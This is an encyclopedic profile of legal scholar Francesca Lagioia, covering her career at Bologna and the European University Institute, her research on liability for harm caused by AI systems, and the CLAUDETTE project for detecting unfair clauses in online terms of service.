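# Francesca Lagioia: her career and work in legal informatics at Bologna and the European University Institute

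## Legal informatics and Lagioia's training, posts and teaching

Francesca Lagioia is an Italian legal scholar and associate professor in the Department of Legal Studies at the University of Bologna, where her subjects are legal informatics, artificial intelligence (AI) and law, and the ethics of AI. Her Bologna profile also lists her as part-time professor at the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate and research university in Florence. She studies who should be legally responsible for harm caused by automated systems and what those systems should be allowed to decide about people. She also works with computer scientists on programs that analyse legal texts, mainly online consumer contracts and privacy policies.

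### Law about computing, computing for law

Legal informatics is the study of how law applies to computing and what computing can do for law. The first half is more familiar. For example, a customer closes her account with an online shop and asks the company to erase her purchase history. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which has applied since May 2018, determines whether the company must comply. A lawyer would consult the statute and the cases, much as she would for any legal question, but she would also need some idea of what the company's computers store and why.

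The second half applies computers to the law itself. When a lawyer searches a database of judgments for a phrase and gets back a ranked list, a program has done a small piece of legal work. Researchers in legal informatics study how to make programs do such work well and how far anyone should rely on the result.

In her *Curriculum Vitae*, Lagioia (2023) divides her interests in nearly the same way. One group covers software agents, computable models of legal reasoning and machine learning for legal material. The other covers internet law, data protection, consumer law, discrimination, human rights, and civil and criminal liability in connection with AI.

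There are two main ways of getting a computer to do legal work, and Lagioia has used both. One is to write the law as logical rules and let the machine draw the conclusions. This is difficult because legal rules have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions. For example, a signed contract binds the signer unless the other side obtained the signature by fraud. The signer can then escape the contract, unless they confirmed it after discovering the fraud. Classical logic is poorly suited to such rules because adding a premise never removes an earlier conclusion. Logicians of law therefore use defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion stands only until a stronger argument defeats it. Lagioia co-wrote a comparison of defeasible systems for legal reasoning in 2019 and an article on argumentation and defeasible reasoning in the law in 2021.

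The other way is machine learning, which means building a program by fitting it to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Lawyers label a few thousand sentences as, say, fair or unfair. The program adjusts its internal numbers until its predictions match the lawyers' labels as closely as possible. It can then predict labels for new sentences. But such a program does not by itself give a legal reason for its answer, and a judge or a consumer may care about the reason as much as the answer.

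Far more of her publications are about machine learning than about logic. The best known of this work is CLAUDETTE, a system that flags potentially unfair or unlawful clauses in terms of service and privacy policies. She and her co-authors have also tried machine learning on judicial decisions, to find arguments in the EU Court of Justice's rulings on fiscal state aid and to predict the outcomes of Italian VAT cases. With Brazilian colleagues, they looked for the factors behind pretrial detention decisions by the Italian and Brazilian supreme courts.

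This kind of research requires both halves of the field. *Francesca Lagioia*, an author profile on the Italian site Consulenzeditoriali, describes part of her work as building AI systems that can identify violations by humans or by other AI systems. Building one requires deciding what counts as a violation, which is a question of law about computing (at least when the possible violation is by a website or an algorithm), and writing a program that can find it.

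Italian universities file every academic post under a national discipline, and Lagioia's is philosophy of law. She also helps to train text classifiers, and legal logic connects the two fields. Anyone who wants to program legal reasoning first needs a theory of what legal reasoning is, and philosophers of law have developed such theories.

### From Bologna to Florence and back

The fullest account of Lagioia's career is her own CV, which is the only source for most of the dates below. Its last entry is a lecture in Lausanne on 8 February 2024, so it dates from about then.

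She took her law degree at Bologna in 2012, with a thesis on corporate criminal liability. She stayed for a doctorate in Law, Science and Technologies from 2013 to 2016, based at CIRSFID, the university's research centre for legal history, philosophy and sociology of law and legal informatics. CIRSFID is now a unit of Alma-AI, Bologna's research institute for human-centred artificial intelligence. Her doctoral thesis dealt with criminal liability and AI systems in e-health (medical care that relies on digital tools). The two theses raise a similar problem for criminal lawyers, since neither a company nor a diagnostic program has a mind in which to look for intent.

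In July 2013, a few months into her doctorate, Lagioia attended a two-week summer school on law and logic at the EUI in Florence. In 2015 she joined ALIAS II, a project on liability for automation in aviation. Giovanni Sartor coordinated the project's EUI team. From March to December 2016 she was a research associate at the EUI, working on ALIAS II and on Lex Robotica, a project on legal responsibility and artificial agents.

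Sartor, who figures in almost all of what follows, is a professor of legal informatics at Bologna. He has also taught that subject and legal theory at the EUI, where he took his doctorate. The *Giovanni Sartor* biography from the Centre for Digital Society, an EUI research centre that he advises, also lists work at the Court of Justice of the European Union and Italy's National Research Council, the chair in jurisprudence at Queen's University Belfast, and the presidency of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law. The EUI appointed him in 2006 and renewed his contract until 2026, according to the European University Institute's *Giovanni Sartor* page. At Bologna he coordinates the CIRSFID unit within Alma-AI, according to the *Giovanni Sartor* profile from Católica Law, a law school in Lisbon. From 2019 to 2024 he led CompuLaw, a project on making law computable,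 funded by the European Research Council.

Lagioia's career has closely followed Sartor's. Of the fourteen national and international research projects Lagioia lists, Sartor led or co-led eight and headed the local team in three more. One of the other three was a Polish-funded project related to CLAUDETTE, under Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, a consumer lawyer at the EUI. Another is a large Italian programme on the foundations of AI. Lagioia leads the third, EQUAL (EQUitable ALgorithms), which studies algorithmic discrimination.

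From September 2017 to August 2018 she held a Max Weber fellowship, the European University Institute's postdoctoral award, with a project on criminal liability and artificial autonomous entities. According to the EUI's *Max Weber Alumni Bio* page, she planned to study how to ascribe liability for highly automated AI systems that work within larger organisations of people and machines, and how to regulate such systems. The fellowship included teacher training, with workshops on course design, supervision and teaching linguistically mixed classes. In May 2018 she lectured to undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona on autonomous vehicles, AI and liability, and CLAUDETTE.

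Lagioia worked part-time at the EUI from September 2018 to October 2019 on the first two CLAUDETTE projects. From October 2018 to October 2019 she was also a postdoctoral researcher at CIRSFID, where she worked on InterLex, an advisory and training system for internet-related private international law, the rules that determine which country's courts and laws govern a cross-border dispute. She was a senior research fellow at the EUI from September 2019 to October 2021, and over roughly the same period taught two courses at Bologna as an adjunct professor.

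In November 2020 Lagioia obtained the Italian national qualification as associate professor. A national committee assesses candidates' publications and records, and universities may then consider those who pass for a post at that level. Bologna made her a tenure-track assistant professor in November 2021, and the EUI made her a part-time professor the following month.

The date of her promotion to associate professor is less certain, but it was probably November 2024. Tenure-track posts like hers, which began in November 2021, normally ran for three years and then became associate professorships if the holder had the qualification and satisfied the university. The other evidence is consistent with this date, since she still described herself as an assistant professor in early 2024 and the University of Bologna's *Francesca Lagioia* page with her 2024/25 courses gives her title as associate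 professor.

Her Bologna post is certain, but it is unclear whether she still holds the Florence one at the end of 2026. One version of the European University Institute (EUI) law department's staff list names her among the part-time professors, with research themes that range from computable law to disinformation. Another version, apparently the later one, omits her and places Sartor at the EUI's Robert Schuman Centre instead of in the department. People evidently move within the institute, so her absence from one department's list does not prove that she has left. The programme for the EQUAL project's closing event in Bologna on 23 January 2026, University of Bologna's *Final Conference*, still gave both affiliations for her and for Sartor. She probably held the EUI post from December 2021 until at least early 2026.

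### What the two affiliations made possible

Giuseppe Contissa, who co-wrote many of Lagioia's papers on liability and on CLAUDETTE, followed a similar path. According to the Council of Europe's *Biography Giuseppe Contissa*, he also took his doctorate at Bologna, worked as a researcher at CIRSFID, and spent time at the EUI as a research associate and Max Weber fellow. Sartor's position at both institutions had in effect made it possible for younger scholars to move between them from one contract to the next.

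One practical benefit of working at both institutions was access to more funding. The EUI's own research council paid for Lex Robotica and the CLAUDETTE series, and the European consumer organisation BEUC shared the cost of the second project. At Bologna, the Italian ministry's programme for research projects of national interest supported EQUAL and LAILA, a project on legal analytics (the search for patterns in large collections of legal documents) for Italian law. A researcher at both institutions could continue a line of work when one of its grants ran out, and the gaps in Lagioia's employment after 2017 are very small.

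Lagioia also had different colleagues at the two institutions. The EUI's law department has members from more than 35 countries and concentrates on law that crosses borders. This is close to ideal for a project on online contracts, because the same terms of service reach consumers all over the EU and the law on unfair terms is largely European. Bologna has a large computer science department, which Lagioia names alongside law and CIRSFID when describing her 2021 post there. Her publications reflect this mixture. By 2025, her page in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Francesca Lagioia*, listed seven journal articles and 24 conference papers, an unusual tally for a professor in a law school.

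CLAUDETTE needed lawyers willing to label thousands of contract clauses and engineers willing to learn what the labels meant, over many years. This collaboration was easier to sustain because the group's central members belonged to both institutions. Lagioia might still have been able to do the work from Bologna alone, since lawyers and computer scientists often collaborate across universities.

Her CV lists her as a scientific member of the earlier projects. She became principal investigator of EQUAL in October 2023. In January 2024 she became scientific coordinator of the fourth CLAUDETTE project, on terms of service in several languages.

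### Teaching

Lagioia teaches both sides of legal informatics, covering computing with law students and law with AI students. According to the University of Bologna's *Francesca Lagioia* course list, she taught the law students in the autumn and the AI students in the spring of the 2025/26 academic year.

| Course in 2025/26 | Students | Credits |
|---|---|---|
| Legal Computer Science | Law | 6 |
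| Artificial Intelligence, Law and Society | Law and legal studies | 7 |
| Seminar: Artificial Intelligence for Law | Law | 2 |
| Ethics in Artificial Intelligence | Master's in artificial intelligence | 6 |
| Computational Ethics | Master's in artificial intelligence | 4 |

An Italian credit represents about 25 hours of a student's work, including private study. The University of Bologna translates *informatica giuridica*, or legal informatics, as "Legal Computer Science". Lagioia taught students with surnames from M to Q, and she seems to share the examining with Contissa, since in February 2026 the university posted a notice from her that sent students to his page for the written test results. The seminar's subtitle, "from Automated Decisions to the Protection of Rights", also describes much of her recent research.

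Since 2021, Lagioia has taught Ethics in Artificial Intelligence to future engineers in the master's programme at Bologna's computer science department. The shorter course covers computational ethics, the attempt to express moral principles in a form that a program can apply. Its relation to moral philosophy is roughly that of computable law to legal theory.

Since 2022 Lagioia has taught algorithmic discrimination, legal analytics and the basics of machine learning in the doctoral programme in Law, Science and Technology, which she completed herself. Since 2021 she has also lectured on AI and data protection to people training as data protection officers, the specialists whom the GDPR obliges many organisations to appoint. She supervises dissertations on similar themes. The University of Bologna lists two recent examples, one on AI and the European Health Data Space (an EU scheme for sharing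 medical records) and the other on freedom of expression online.

Lagioia was a student at the EUI's summer school on law and logic in 2013 and an academic assistant there in 2017. She attended the EUI's summer school on AI and law in 2019, when its syllabus ranged from rule-based systems to machine learning, and lectured there in 2021. She has taught at KU Leuven's summer school on the law, ethics and policy of AI since 2023, and earlier gave single lectures at summer schools in Pisa and Pavia.

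### Academic service

The two main conferences in AI and law are ICAIL, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, and JURIX, on legal knowledge and information systems. Lagioia helped choose the papers for both as a programme committee member from 2021 to 2023. She did the same from 2020 to 2022 for ASAIL, a workshop on the automated analysis of legal texts, and helped organise its 2023 edition. She is on the editorial board of *i-lex*, a journal of law, cognitive science and AI, and has reviewed for *Artificial Intelligence and Law* and *Philosophy & Technology*, among others. Her memberships include the Italian Society for Legal Philosophy and the Association for Computational Linguistics.

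Lagioia also spoke at a conference of the German justice ministry in 2020 on machine analysis of consumer contracts, at a European Parliament webinar on AI in 2021, and at a 2023 expert hearing on virtual worlds held by the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. She sits on the scientific advisory boards of the company Immanence and of JuLIA, an EU-funded project on justice, fundamental rights and AI.

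## Liability for harm caused by automated systems

Civil liability is the duty to compensate someone for harm. It usually depends on fault, such as carelessness, but the producer of a defective product can owe compensation even without being at fault. Criminal liability exposes an offender to punishment by the state, and for most serious crimes the prosecutor must prove a guilty state of mind as well as a forbidden act.

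Civil and criminal liability are easiest to apply when one person chose an action and controlled it. Automation divides the work and the control. For example, a program proposes a drug, a doctor approves it and a nurse administers it. Two years earlier, an engineer decided which data the program would ignore. If the patient dies, the family may struggle to show whose fault it was, and a prosecutor may find nobody with a guilty mind. Lagioia's work on liability deals with both problems.

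### From the cockpit to the hospital

Part of her method came from aviation, where pilots and air traffic controllers had long shared their tasks with machines. The ALIAS projects, which Lagioia joined in 2015, studied how this affected liability. Contissa had co-written an article on the subject for an aerospace journal in 2013. In her doctoral thesis, Lagioia thanks him for much of what she learned.

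Lagioia's 2016 thesis, *Responsabilita Penale e Automazione nell'E-Health*, relies on a scale that aviation lawyers were already using to analyse tasks and responsibilities. Luca Save and Beatrice Feuerberg published the scale, called the Level of Automation Taxonomy, in 2012. It divides a job into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Each function has its own score, starting at zero for work that a person does unaided. A machine can therefore be fully automatic at acquiring information and have no part in acting on it.

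Lagioia asked how far a doctor may legitimately rely on an automated system, and who is criminally liable if the patient is injured or dies. She treats health care as a socio-technical system, in which equipment and procedures interact with people's habits, values and working relations. A well-designed machine can fail in a badly organised ward. If a program overlooks a relevant study, the omission may go unnoticed through diagnosis and prescription until the patient is harmed.

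This view moves attention from the culprit to the conditions that led to the mistake. It also led Lagioia to propose that Italy bar hospital reports of errors and near misses from use in court, as she says Australia and Denmark had done. Hospitals learn from these reports, but staff who fear prosecution have a reason not to file them.

Her main conclusion is that liability depends on the level of automation. If a person does a task unaided, that person is liable. If the machine does it all, liability moves to the producer, or to the system itself if the law ever allowed it. In between, as when a doctor and a program reach a decision together, it becomes harder to establish what caused an error, and both user and producer run a greater risk of liability.

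She also concludes that punishing an AI system is pointless, because a conviction would not deter it and it could not understand that it had done wrong. If neither the programmer nor the user was at fault, she proposes repairing the system so that it does not repeat the violation. She also proposes building "normative agents", programs that represent rules and take them into account when choosing what to do.

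### Dr Watson's wrong prescription

The thesis ends with a scenario about Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Hospitals later tried it as a clinical decision support system, a program that suggests diagnoses and treatments. Lagioia and Contissa developed the scenario into a fuller analysis in *The Strange Case of Dr. Watson* (2020), where they also scored Watson.

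| Function | Watson's level | Division of work |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 5 out of 5 | Watson selects from patient records and medical literature by criteria the doctor cannot see |
| Analysing information | 5 out of 5 | Watson weighs the evidence for and against each diagnosis |
| Deciding | 2 out of 6 | Watson ranks the options with confidence scores, and the doctor chooses one or rejects them all |
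| Acting | 0 out of 8 | Medical staff give the treatment |

Lagioia and Contissa consider a case in which Watson identifies the disease correctly but, because of an internal failure, recommends the wrong treatment. The doctor follows the recommendation and the patient dies. They think the producer may be liable for defective technology, and that the bodies that certified the system may also be liable if something went wrong in its clinical tests. They doubt that the doctor should be liable merely for following the advice.

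The doctor loses that protection if there was good evidence against the recommendation, such as wrong results from Watson in similar cases. The doctor also loses it by neglecting information that Watson lacked, such as the patient's pregnancy.

Liability depends on which tasks are automated. If a doctor searched the literature by hand and missed a warning, the mistake would be the doctor's own. When Watson misses it, the fault lies in selection criteria that its designers set, so responsibility traces back to the producer. An overdose given by a nurse remains a human error because Watson plays no part in administering drugs. If it did, the producer would bear more of the risk.

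In the article's scenarios, the hospital has no separate share of the liability. But the article's general principle is that liability shifts towards the organisations that design, deploy, integrate and maintain the technology, which would include a hospital that installed Watson badly. In many countries hospitals are also liable in civil law for their employees' negligence, so the family might well sue the hospital first.

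The doctor's defence relies on the principle of legitimate expectation, which allows people to trust that others have done their part properly. Lagioia and Contissa cite two rulings in which Italy's Court of Cassation extended this principle to medical devices with the CE mark, which indicates conformity with EU safety rules, unless the defect is obvious. In one ruling, the court linked the protection to the full quality checks required for class III, the highest risk class. A doctor therefore has stronger legal protection when using a higher-risk device, because outsiders have examined it more thoroughly.

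It is uncertain whether Watson would qualify. Under the EU's medical device regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally belongs to class IIa, which covers moderate risk. It belongs to class III if the decisions it informs may cause death or irreversible harm, and for Watson that depends on the patient. The authors would make the level of automation a criterion for classification, which would put Watson in class III.

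They also ask whose judgment should prevail when doctor and machine disagree. If Watson had the final word, a doctor who overrode correct advice would be liable. They reject this approach because patients differ in their biology and values, Watson cannot explain its reasoning, and patients need to trust the person treating them. However, treating Watson as only a reference tool would ignore how much of the work it does. They prefer shared authority, in which the doctor supervises the system and decides when to rely on it, and the standard of care reflects the abilities of both.

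This seems the right answer for the pregnant patient, since the doctor has a fact that the program lacks. It is less helpful when the error is in Watson's analysis. The doctor is supposed to notice good evidence against the advice but cannot see how the program reached that advice, and a court would have much the same difficulty.

The article is also too uncritical of Watson. It repeats a health insurance executive's claim that Watson diagnosed lung cancer correctly 90% of the time, against 50% for doctors, without describing the tests. IBM sold much of its Watson Health business in 2022. But the scoring method does not depend on Watson's success and would work for any system that divides tasks in a similar way.

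The EU has since revised the Product Liability Directive to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The law firm Law & More notes in *AI liability* that the European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive and that the AI Act creates no claim for damages. Outside product liability, people harmed by AI therefore depend largely on national law.

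### Can a program commit a crime?

Compensation does not settle whether anyone is criminally liable. In 2014 a group of artists gave a shopping bot, the Random Darknet Shopper, $100 a week in Bitcoin to spend at random on a dark-web market. It bought fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera and ten ecstasy pills, among other things, for an exhibition in Switzerland. The public prosecutor seized the bot but later dropped the case because of the public interest in the questions the artwork raised.

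Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, use the bot to examine a possible gap in the law. If its owners had neither intended nor recklessly risked a drug purchase, no one would be criminally responsible for the criminal act. Lex Robotica, which Lagioia worked on in 2016, had much the same subject, so it probably contributed more to this article than to her work on hospitals.

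The authors first consider the outward act that a crime requires, the *actus reus*. The act need not be voluntary. A sleepwalker who breaks a vase has performed it, although no court should convict him. Software can meet this requirement fairly easily, as the bot did when it bought the pills.

The next requirement is *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which for an intentional crime means being aware of the facts and intending to do the act. The paper's account of awareness comes from research on human performance, which divides awareness into perceiving one's surroundings, understanding them and predicting what will happen next. A self-driving car does all three, in its own way, when it detects a pedestrian, recognises the danger and predicts where she will step.

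Lagioia and Sartor draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who described intention as commitment to a plan. Engineers have built programs on this model, with separate stores for beliefs, goals and plans. Suppose such a program has fifteen minutes to find the lowest price for a song. It searches, records the belief that one seller is cheapest, and commits to buying from that seller. In Lagioia and Sartor's view, the program now intends to buy the song.

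One may object that this is intention in name only. The authors concede that AI systems are far from human psychology, and claim only that the program's states, described abstractly enough, play the same role. Distinguishing intended from unintended harm has some practical value. A medical robot might give a patient a fatal drug because it lacked information about an allergy. Another might have that information and give the drug anyway, to save the cost of treatment. The second robot's defect is more dangerous, and the law may need to treat it differently.

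Proving intention is harder because many current AI agents run on neural networks and have no separate list of plans for an investigator to read. For such cases, the authors suggest that courts could presume, as they already do with people, that an agent acting with full awareness intends the highly likely results of its actions.

Besides acting intentionally, an offender must be able to recognise reasons and respond to them. A program that treats an expected fine as a cost and changes its behaviour to avoid the fine has this ability in a limited, self-interested form. But it resembles what the literature calls a partial psychopath, a person who understands rules and penalties but not why it is wrong to hurt people. Some scholars argue that such people should not be punished, because they cannot understand the wrong they are blamed for. On that view, the program should not be punished either.

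Lagioia and Sartor reply that the law generally does hold psychopaths responsible. The case for excusing them rests on their fundamental rights, and an AI system has none unless we decide to give it some. Moral motivation is therefore unnecessary for responsibility. This answers the objection that punishment would be unfair to the machine. But if nothing can be unfair to the machine, it is hard to see what blaming it would mean, and deterrence is the main reason left for punishing it.

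Lagioia and Sartor largely accept this, and would decide the matter on pragmatic grounds. A trading program could pay fines from its own fund or lose access to a market. To be subject to criminal law, it would need to be a legal person only in the thin sense of having at least one legal duty. To pay its own fines, it would also need the capacity to own assets under private law. Still, they call punishing AI systems "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative" in present circumstances. A simpler scheme would fine the user, who would then deduct the fine from the money the program is trying to maximise. This would give the program the same incentive without making it a legal person.

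The newer argument partly revises the thesis, which had ruled out deterring a machine. It is sound for a program whose objective is to make money and that can predict fines. But someone who can adjust a program's objectives can often forbid the conduct directly, which was the remedy in the thesis.

For now, Lagioia and Sartor would focus on the liability of people. They argue that civil damages are not enough, because a bot that buys drugs causes no loss to compensate, a failed attempt to kill may cause no damage, and fraud can remain profitable if victims rarely detect it. They would extend recklessness to users who know that a system might commit a certain kind of crime, even if they did not foresee the specific crime. They also consider a separate offence of creating or deploying a criminal AI system, and penalties for failing to build legal norms into AI systems. Some of these changes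 would need new legislation, because there can be no punishment without a law.

The wider notion of recklessness would need careful limits, because almost anyone who releases a capable general-purpose agent knows it might do something illegal, and few people would want to treat them all as suspects.

Other scholars have gone further towards punishing machines. Giannini, in *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, classes Lagioia and Sartor as "moderates" and Gabriel Hallevy, whose models of AI liability Lagioia had examined in her thesis, as an "expansionist". Sartor later extended the argument about deterrence with Nerantzi in *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024), which proposes a system of deterrence separate from criminal law for machines that nobody can meaningfully blame but that weigh sanctions as a disadvantage when choosing how to act.

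Lagioia's Italian monograph on AI in health care, published by Giappichelli in 2020, combines her work on hospitals and criminal law. It adds a survey of the technology, from surgical robots to systems for rehabilitation and personal care, and covers defective products and medical malpractice at greater length. Another section covers negligent crimes by AI systems, whereas the 2019 article concentrates on intention. This section is useful for hospitals because doctors who face prosecution are far more likely to have been careless than to have meant harm.

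### The ethical knob

With Watson, control had moved from the user to the machine and its designers. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) consider returning some of it to the user. They imagine a self-driving car with a knob that lets the passenger decide beforehand how to weigh their own life against the lives of others. The setting would apply in an accident where someone is likely to die whatever the car does.

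Lagioia and her co-authors were responding to a survey by Jean-François Bonnefon and his colleagues, which found that people approved of cars programmed to minimise deaths but would rather ride in one that protected its passengers. Many people might therefore refuse to use impartial cars if the law required them, while manufacturers who were free to choose would have a commercial reason to favour their customers over pedestrians.

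In the simplest version, the altruistic setting always favours other people, the egoistic setting always favours the passenger, and the impartial setting minimises deaths. Because the outcomes of real crashes are uncertain, "The Ethical Knob" also describes a continuous knob, which gives the passenger's life a weight between 0 and 1 and the other person's life the remainder. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and takes the course with the lower result.

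One of their examples involves one passenger and one pedestrian. If the car swerves, the passenger has a 50% chance of dying. If it continues straight, the pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying. The weights of 0.2 and 0.8 below are illustrative.

| Setting | Passenger's weight | Pedestrian's weight | Swerving | Going straight | Car's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Swerves |
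| Impartial | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | Swerves |
| Egoistic | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Goes straight |

The car swerves if the passenger values their own life less than 1.8 times as much as the pedestrian's, and stays on course if they value it more.

If the knob is on the egoistic setting, the pedestrian probably dies, and the first question is whether the passenger who chose that setting is liable. Contissa and colleagues think the passenger might escape criminal liability through the defence of necessity, which can excuse people who harm others to save themselves from serious danger. The passenger could still owe compensation, and an insurer would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting. The manufacturer would in principle have no more liability than the maker of an ordinary car, unless the knob allowed settings that led to illegal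 behaviour. At the other two settings, the car avoids the pedestrian and the passenger bears a risk accepted in advance.

A programmer who fixed the car's choice at the factory would be in a weaker legal position, because programmers are not in danger themselves and legal systems differ on whether necessity covers someone who sacrifices one stranger for another. Lagioia and her co-authors think no jurisdiction would allow a programmer to sacrifice several pedestrians to save one passenger, although a human driver in the same emergency might have an excuse.

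The knob has no effect if the passenger is not at risk. Lagioia and her co-authors would then have the car minimise expected deaths. They reject an alternative inspired by John Rawls, under which the car would protect whoever faces the worst risk. Suppose that going straight gives one pedestrian a 90% chance of dying, while swerving gives each of three bystanders a 60% chance. The Rawlsian car swerves, because 60% is the lower individual risk, but this doubles expected deaths from 0.9 to 1.8. Someone who did not know which of the four people they would be should prefer the car to go straight, since their own chance of dying would then be 22.5% instead of 45%.

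The weakest part of the proposal is the defence of necessity, which the paper acknowledges requires a present danger and a proportionate response. A driver with a second to react is plainly in danger, but a passenger who turns the knob at home is not. "The Ethical Knob" answers that the passenger's life is at stake in the crash, and that the passenger anticipated this when choosing the setting.

Extreme settings of the knob raise a problem of proportion. If a passenger values his own life 99 times as much as another person's, the car would kill a pedestrian for certain to avoid a 2% risk to the passenger. Lagioia and her co-authors doubt that necessity would cover this, and leave it to legislators and courts to decide how much selfishness the knob may allow. In a 2020 paper, Lagioia returned to the knob using a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions and improves them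 over successive generations.

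## Unfair contract terms and their automatic detection in the CLAUDETTE project

Online services usually offer everybody the same contract, and a customer who dislikes a clause can only go elsewhere. A 1993 EU directive limits what businesses may put in such contracts. CLAUDETTE, short for "clause detector", searches them for clauses that may breach the directive. Lagioia has worked on it since its first published experiment in 2017.

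### What makes a term unfair

Under Article 3 of Directive 93/13, a term is unfair if the parties did not negotiate it individually and if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and obligations, to the consumer's detriment. The directive excludes the price from this test if the contract states it plainly, even if, for example, a streaming service charges twice as much as its rivals. A clause that lets the service delete films its customers have bought, at any time and for no reason, is much more likely to be unfair.

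Lagioia, Jabłonowska and colleagues explain in *AI in Search of Unfairness in Consumer Contracts* (2022) that courts assess the imbalance by comparing the clause with the national rules that would apply without it. An unfair clause does not bind the consumer, though the rest of the contract normally stands. An annex to the directive lists clauses that may be unfair, such as those excluding liability for a customer's death or injury. The list is only a guide, and there is no EU-wide list of clauses that are always unfair.

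Consumers can challenge a clause in court, but few people sue over an app's terms. Every member state therefore also allows consumer organisations or public agencies to challenge standard clauses without waiting for a customer's dispute.

### The case for AI on the consumer's side

Unfair terms were still common. *CLAUDETTE* (Lippi, Palka and colleagues, 2018), the project's main technical study, cites an estimate that reading privacy policies alone would take an internet user over 200 hours a year. Consumer bodies have the power to act against unfair terms but lack the staff to read all these documents.

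Companies use machine learning to predict and influence what their customers do. Lippi, Contissa and colleagues (2019) argued in *Consumer protection requires artificial intelligence* that automated tools could strengthen consumers too. At a Bologna seminar, Lagioia, Lippi and Torroni (2020) drew on the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who thought that the main defence against economic power was an opposing power. They argued in *The right AIs for the rights of citizens* that this opposing power now needs AI as well.

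The argument is more convincing for agencies than for individuals, because an agency can make a company remove a suspect clause. A consumer who learns about the clause still cannot change it, and a rival service may well use the same one. Lippi and colleagues divide the agency lawyer's work into finding contracts, searching them for suspect clauses, assessing those clauses and preparing a case, and CLAUDETTE automates only the search.

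### The team

Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz brought expertise in consumer law, and Przemysław Pałka in law and technology. With Yannis Panagis, they had published an article on the digital control of unfair online terms in 2017. The group's earlier program, uTerms, relied on a hand-written grammar. Marco Lippi, then at the University of Modena and Reggio Emilia, and Paolo Torroni, of Bologna's computer science department, brought expertise in machine learning. Sartor, Contissa and Lagioia came from legal informatics. These roles are inferred from the members' departments and other work, and were surely less distinct in practice.

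Lagioia wrote the 2017 pilot study, which used 20 contracts, with seven co-authors, and the larger study that followed with six. She was first author of a 2019 paper on explaining why the system flags a clause. She then co-led a survey of contract clauses with Agnieszka Jabłonowska, a consumer law scholar, and a multilingual study with Andrea Galassi, a computer scientist at Bologna. In January 2024 she became scientific coordinator of the fourth CLAUDETTE project.

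### Labelling fifty contracts

For the main study, the team chose 50 contracts from large platforms, including Airbnb, Dropbox, Netflix and Tinder, and used the latest version for European customers. They looked for eight kinds of clause. Five came from earlier work by the legal scholars Marco Loos and Joasia Luzak, and the team added arbitration, content removal and "contract by using". Legal experts graded each relevant passage 1 for clearly fair, 2 for potentially unfair or 3 for clearly unfair.

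| Clause | How the experts graded it | Unfair clauses | Contracts (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation of liability | 2 for broad exclusions; 3 for injury, intent or gross negligence | 296 | 49 |
| Unilateral termination | 2 if for stated reasons; 3 if for any reason or without notice | 236 | 48 |
| Unilateral change | Always 2 | 188 | 49 |
| Content removal | 2 if on stated conditions; 3 if at the provider's full discretion | 118 | 45 |
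| Contract by using the service | Always 2 | 117 | 48 |
| Choice of law | 1 for the law of the consumer's country; otherwise 2 | 70 | 47 |
| Jurisdiction | 1 for the consumer's local courts; 3 for courts elsewhere | 68 | 40 |
| Arbitration | 2 if binding; 3 if abroad or not based on law | 44 | 28 |

The grades follow the case law. Unilateral changes always received a 2 because the EU Court of Justice had not yet ruled on them, although the directive's annex suggests they are suspect. The experts agreed closely. Galassi, Lagioia and colleagues (2024) report a Cohen's kappa of 0.871 in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages*. This measure corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1.

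Dropbox's terms, for example, send disputes to "the federal or state courts of San Francisco County, California". The customer did not negotiate this clause, and a customer in Bologna would have to sue in California. The clause is labelled "j3", with "j" for jurisdiction because it concerns where a dispute will be heard, and a grade of 3 because the Court of Justice has held a comparable clause unfair.

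The next sentence in the contract exempts people whose own law lets them sue in their own country, and gives EU member states as an example. The experts labelled it "j1", meaning clearly fair. For the customer in Bologna, this second sentence largely cancels the first. A program that reads one sentence at a time would still flag the first. Lippi and colleagues acknowledge that a later exception can make such a clause fair.

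### Training and testing the detector

The team split the contracts into sentences and dropped fragments of fewer than five words. This left 9,414 sentences, 1,032 of them unfair (grlades 2 and 3). The simplest programs represented each sentence by its words, word pairs and their parts of speech, and ignored the rest of its structure. A support vector machine, a standard method for sorting examples into two classes, then learned how strongly each of these features indicated that a sentence was fair or unfair.

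To test a program, the researchers trained it on 49 contracts and had it predict the labels in the remaining one, repeating this for all 50. Companies reuse their own phrasing, so if sentences from the same contract had appeared in both training and testing, the program could have scored well by recognising one company's wording.

Precision is the share of flagged sentences that the experts had also marked as unfair. Recall is the share of unfair sentences that the program found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

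| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every sentence | 0.123 | 1.000 | 0.217 |
| Long short-term memory network | 0.696 | 0.723 | 0.698 |
| Convolutional neural network | 0.729 | 0.739 | 0.722 |
| Eight support vector machines, one per category | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.784 |
| Vote among five systems | 0.828 | 0.798 | 0.806 |

Accuracy, the share of all sentences that a program labels correctly, would have been a poor measure. A program that never flags anything would be 89% accurate because it labels all 8,382 fair sentences correctly, yet it would find no unfair ones. The five-system vote, which finds about 820 unfair sentences, would score only seven points higher, at roughly 96%.

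The two neural networks did worse than the older word-count method, perhaps because 50 contracts were too few to train them well. Word counts also suit this task unusually well because lawyers copy phrases from contract to contract. The most useful word pairs included "sole discretion", "any time" and "terminate your".

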